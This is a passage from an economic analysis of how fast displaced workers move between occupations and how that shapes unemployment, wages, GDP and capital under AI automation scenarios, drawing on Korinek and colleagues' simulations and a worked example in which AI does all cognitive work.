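Korinek and colleagues never report a run that changes only the search discount, the number that governs how easily displaced workers switch to another group of occupations. The discount falls from one scenario to the next, but AI also becomes more capable and employers advertise jobs faster. In the survey runs, it varies along with four other answers. One run combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's search discount, but it also adds more automation, removes new tasks and makes capital scarcer. Anthropic's interactive version lets users choose how long re-employment takes, so they could try changing only that.

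In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose jobs equal to about 13 per cent of the labour force. Unemployment would stay at its normal 3.8 per cent if everyone who lost a job could switch freely, and would reach about 17 per cent if nobody could switch and employers cut the same number of jobs. In the substantial scenario, these limits are 3.8 and about 6 per cent, so even if nobody could switch, unemployment would be well below the extreme scenario's 11.9 per cent. The amount of AI matters more than ease of switching until displacement becomes very large.

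The paper's equations also imply that if workers could switch freely, GDP in the extreme scenario would be about 44 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 32 per cent in the published run. In the substantial scenario, it would be about 9 per cent higher, compared with 8.3 per cent.

The run with fully flexible wages helps separate the causes of the 12-point loss in the extreme scenario. In that run almost everyone works but very few people change group, and GDP is 37 per cent higher than without AI. So roughly seven points of the loss come from people staying in groups where their work is worth less, and four or five from people having no work.

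Models of other transitions do vary worker mobility while holding other assumptions fixed. *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2026) simulates European climate policy from 2026 to 2035. When workers move slowly, fossil energy and mining have too many workers while low-carbon energy has vacancies. Faster movement substantially reduces both the surplus and the vacancies.

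*Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) compares rapid, frictional and sticky mobility. With sticky mobility, working hours in a sector often differ from the reference level by 8 to 10 per cent of the sector's initial employment. Faster mobility generally narrows these gaps, which measure pressure to move, not unemployment. Results from both models support the view that mismatches between workers and jobs are very sensitive to mobility.

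### Average pay depends more on capital

The elasticity of capital supply (how much the capital stock grows when its return rises) affects average pay and GDP more than wage rigidity does. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 3 and also try the values below.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Elasticity 1 | 3 (published scenario) | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
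| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| Net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

Automation creates demand for machines and computing power to do work that people used to do. If investors can supply this capital without a higher return, workers get the gains from lower costs. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more and take those gains. When the elasticity of capital supply is about 2, the average wage is about the same as it would be without AI.

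The value of 3 is half of one published long-run estimate. Korinek and colleagues say it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. That is reasonable for data centres but less so for the houses, clinics and power lines that growth outside cognitive work would need. In Allen's account of early industrial Britain, capital took decades to catch up, which suggests a lower value for a period this short.

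The formula for the cognitive employment target does not include the supply of capital, so capital does not change how many people have to leave cognitive work. The average wage could fall even if better retraining let displaced workers move into other work, and it could rise with plentiful capital even if they were unable to move.

The two problems can also occur together. One run combines the substantial scenario's AI with harder switching, more automation and an elasticity of 1. In that run, GDP is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take 84 per cent of the gain in GDP. In the extreme scenario, doing so would take a much smaller share of the gain, so the biggest technological change is not necessarily the hardest to compensate for.

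### What happens when AI can do all cognitive work

So far, the output lost because workers move slowly has been a few per cent. The loss becomes much larger if AI takes over all cognitive work while other occupations still need people. Korinek and colleagues allow for this in the long run, since they set the eventual limit of what AI can do at all cognitive tasks.

Suppose this happens overnight, and that AI can do an unlimited amount of cognitive work. Leave out other capital for the moment. With an elasticity of substitution across tasks of 0.5, output is

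*Y* = 1 / (0.624/*x*₁ + 0.376/*x*₂),

where *x*₁ is the amount of cognitive work and *x*₂ the amount of other work, both measured relative to their starting levels. The weights are the two groups' shares of employment. As *x*₁ grows without limit, the first term disappears, leaving

*Y* = *x*₂ / 0.376.

If nobody moves, *x*₂ stays at 1 and output rises 2.7-fold. If everybody moves, the whole workforce does the work that 37.6 per cent of it did before, so *x*₂ rises to 1/0.376, or about 2.7, and output rises 7.1-fold.

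The next table shows how far output would have risen at each historical rate of adjustment. In every row, output starts at 2.7 times its old level and rises towards 7.1 times.

| Reallocation rate per year | After 3.5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 2.7% | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 3% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

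At 2.7 per cent a year, output after ten years would be about half what it would be if everyone had moved at once. Retirement and the entry of new workers would help over longer periods. Adding 2 per cent a year for them raises the 30-year figure in that row from 5.1 to 6.0.

In this example, the people already doing the remaining work earn 7.1 times their old pay whether or not displaced workers join them. Cognitive work has become almost free, so nearly all spending goes on what people still do, and each extra person adds as much output as the one before. Only the displaced workers lose income if they don't move. Electricians would have no economic reason to keep former accountants out of their trade, although they would if other inputs were scarce.

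The elasticity of substitution changes how much output rises, but not the ratio between output when everybody moves and output when nobody does. With GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, output rises 4.5-fold if nobody moves and 12-fold if everybody does. With an elasticity of 0.25, it rises 1.4-fold and 3.7-fold. The ratio is 2.7 in both cases, because output is proportional to the amount of remaining work for any elasticity below one.

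Other capital changes the answer more. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, tasks that machines and buildings already performed before AI account for 40 per cent of income. If the amount of these tasks cannot grow, they become a bottleneck too. Output is then

1 / (0.4 + 0.2256/*x*₂),

which gives a 1.6-fold rise if nobody moves and a 2.1-fold rise if everybody does. Moving people now adds only 29 per cent, since new electricians are of limited use without buildings to wire. How much a country gains from moving its workers therefore depends on how fast it can also build.

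Unlimited cognitive work is an extreme assumption, but machines do tend to improve faster than people. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that in the United States, capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth can accelerate only after the economy has automated the vast majority of its bottlenecks. The longer that takes, the more output depends on people moving into the work that remains. If robots took over that work after five years, most of the difference between the rows would never appear.

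### Speed and destination

If people move at any constant rate above zero, everyone eventually moves, and output in the example reaches 7.1 times its old level. A slower rate only delays that gain. Permanent losses arise when people never move, leave the labour force or end up in less productive work.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives an idea of how much it matters which jobs workers move to. It holds the amount of automation fixed and varies whether workers tend to move towards high-skill or low-skill work. The figures are in the model's own units and describe the economy after it has settled down.

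| Direction of movement | Share of workers in high-skill work | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low-skill work | 31% | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 50% | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| Towards high-skill work | 69% | 1.82 | 1.16 |

Output is 67 per cent higher when workers move up than when they move down, and consumption is 91 per cent higher. The direction of movement is assumed, so the comparison can't predict which way AI will push people. But it is a reason to distrust a model that counts any new job as a full recovery. British miners who found other work took lasting pay cuts. If those cuts reflected lower productivity, a high reallocation rate would have hidden a lasting loss of output.

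### Whether slower automation would be better

Policy conclusions can be more sensitive than forecasts, because a modest change in an assumption can reverse them. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that, with an exit rate of 3 per cent a year, Colombia should still have had a quarter of its original tariff in place ten years after its reform began. With a rate of 20 per cent, the steep cut Colombia made within two years would have been about right.

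In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, fast adoption raises welfare only if AI makes labour at least 7.2 per cent more productive. The next table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects that threshold.

| Assumption | Range he tried | Productivity gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI eventually takes over | 25% to 45% | 3.8% to 9.9% |
| Workers the system can place per year | 5.25% to 0.44% of the workforce | 3.4% to 9.0% |
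| Value of time outside work, relative to lost earnings | 72% to 30% | 6.1% to 9.5% |
| How easily growing sectors absorb more workers (elasticity of demand for labour) | 1.5 to 6 | 7.2% to 8.0% |

Placement capacity matters almost as much as the total amount of automation. With the larger of the two OECD productivity gains he considers, 9.4 per cent, adoption in 4.4 years produces higher welfare than adoption in 14.6 years at every capacity he tried. With the smaller gain, 4.1 per cent, the faster adoption is better only when capacity is ample. In the main scenario, shortening adoption again, to 2.2 years, would improve welfare further only if AI raised productivity by at least 11 per cent, which is more than either OECD figure.

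Not every argument for slower automation depends on mobility. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation raises efficiency because workers cannot borrow. Lower mobility hardly changed this gain, at least with automation at its historical pace.

### Ranking the results

The ranking below compares results when workers move freely with results when they move slowly or not at all. The 2030 figures are from the extreme scenario, and the figures for later years are from the example in which AI does all cognitive work. That example is a much larger shock, so the two columns show which outcomes matter at each horizon, not how one economy would develop.

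| Outcome, from most to least sensitive by 2030 | By 2030 | After 10 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of cognitive workers compared with others | Equal with free movement, 34% lower in the published scenario | Very sensitive for anyone who has not moved |
| Unemployment | 4% with free movement, about 17% if nobody switches | Less sensitive if pay falls or people stop looking for work |
| GDP | 44% above the no-AI path with free movement, 32% in the published scenario | Very sensitive: after 10 years, 7.1 times its old level with free movement, 3.7 times at 2.7% a year |
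| Average wage of people in work | 7% above the no-AI path with free movement, 10% in the published scenario | Depends heavily on capital and on who is counted |

Adjustment speed mostly affects who gains and who loses by 2030. The pay gap between cognitive and other work is most sensitive to it, followed by unemployment, although rigid wages can make slow adjustment show up as unemployment instead of a pay gap. GDP is less sensitive because most of the early gain comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply. The average wage depends more on the supply of capital than on how fast workers move to new work.

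Over the following decades, output could become the result that depends most on adjustment speed. AI would by then have made cognitive work cheap, and further growth would depend on how many people did the remaining work. In something like the substantial scenario, a modeller forecasting GDP for 2030 can assume that workers move freely and be wrong by less than one percentage point. In a forecast for 2040, the same assumption could nearly double predicted output if physical work still needed people.
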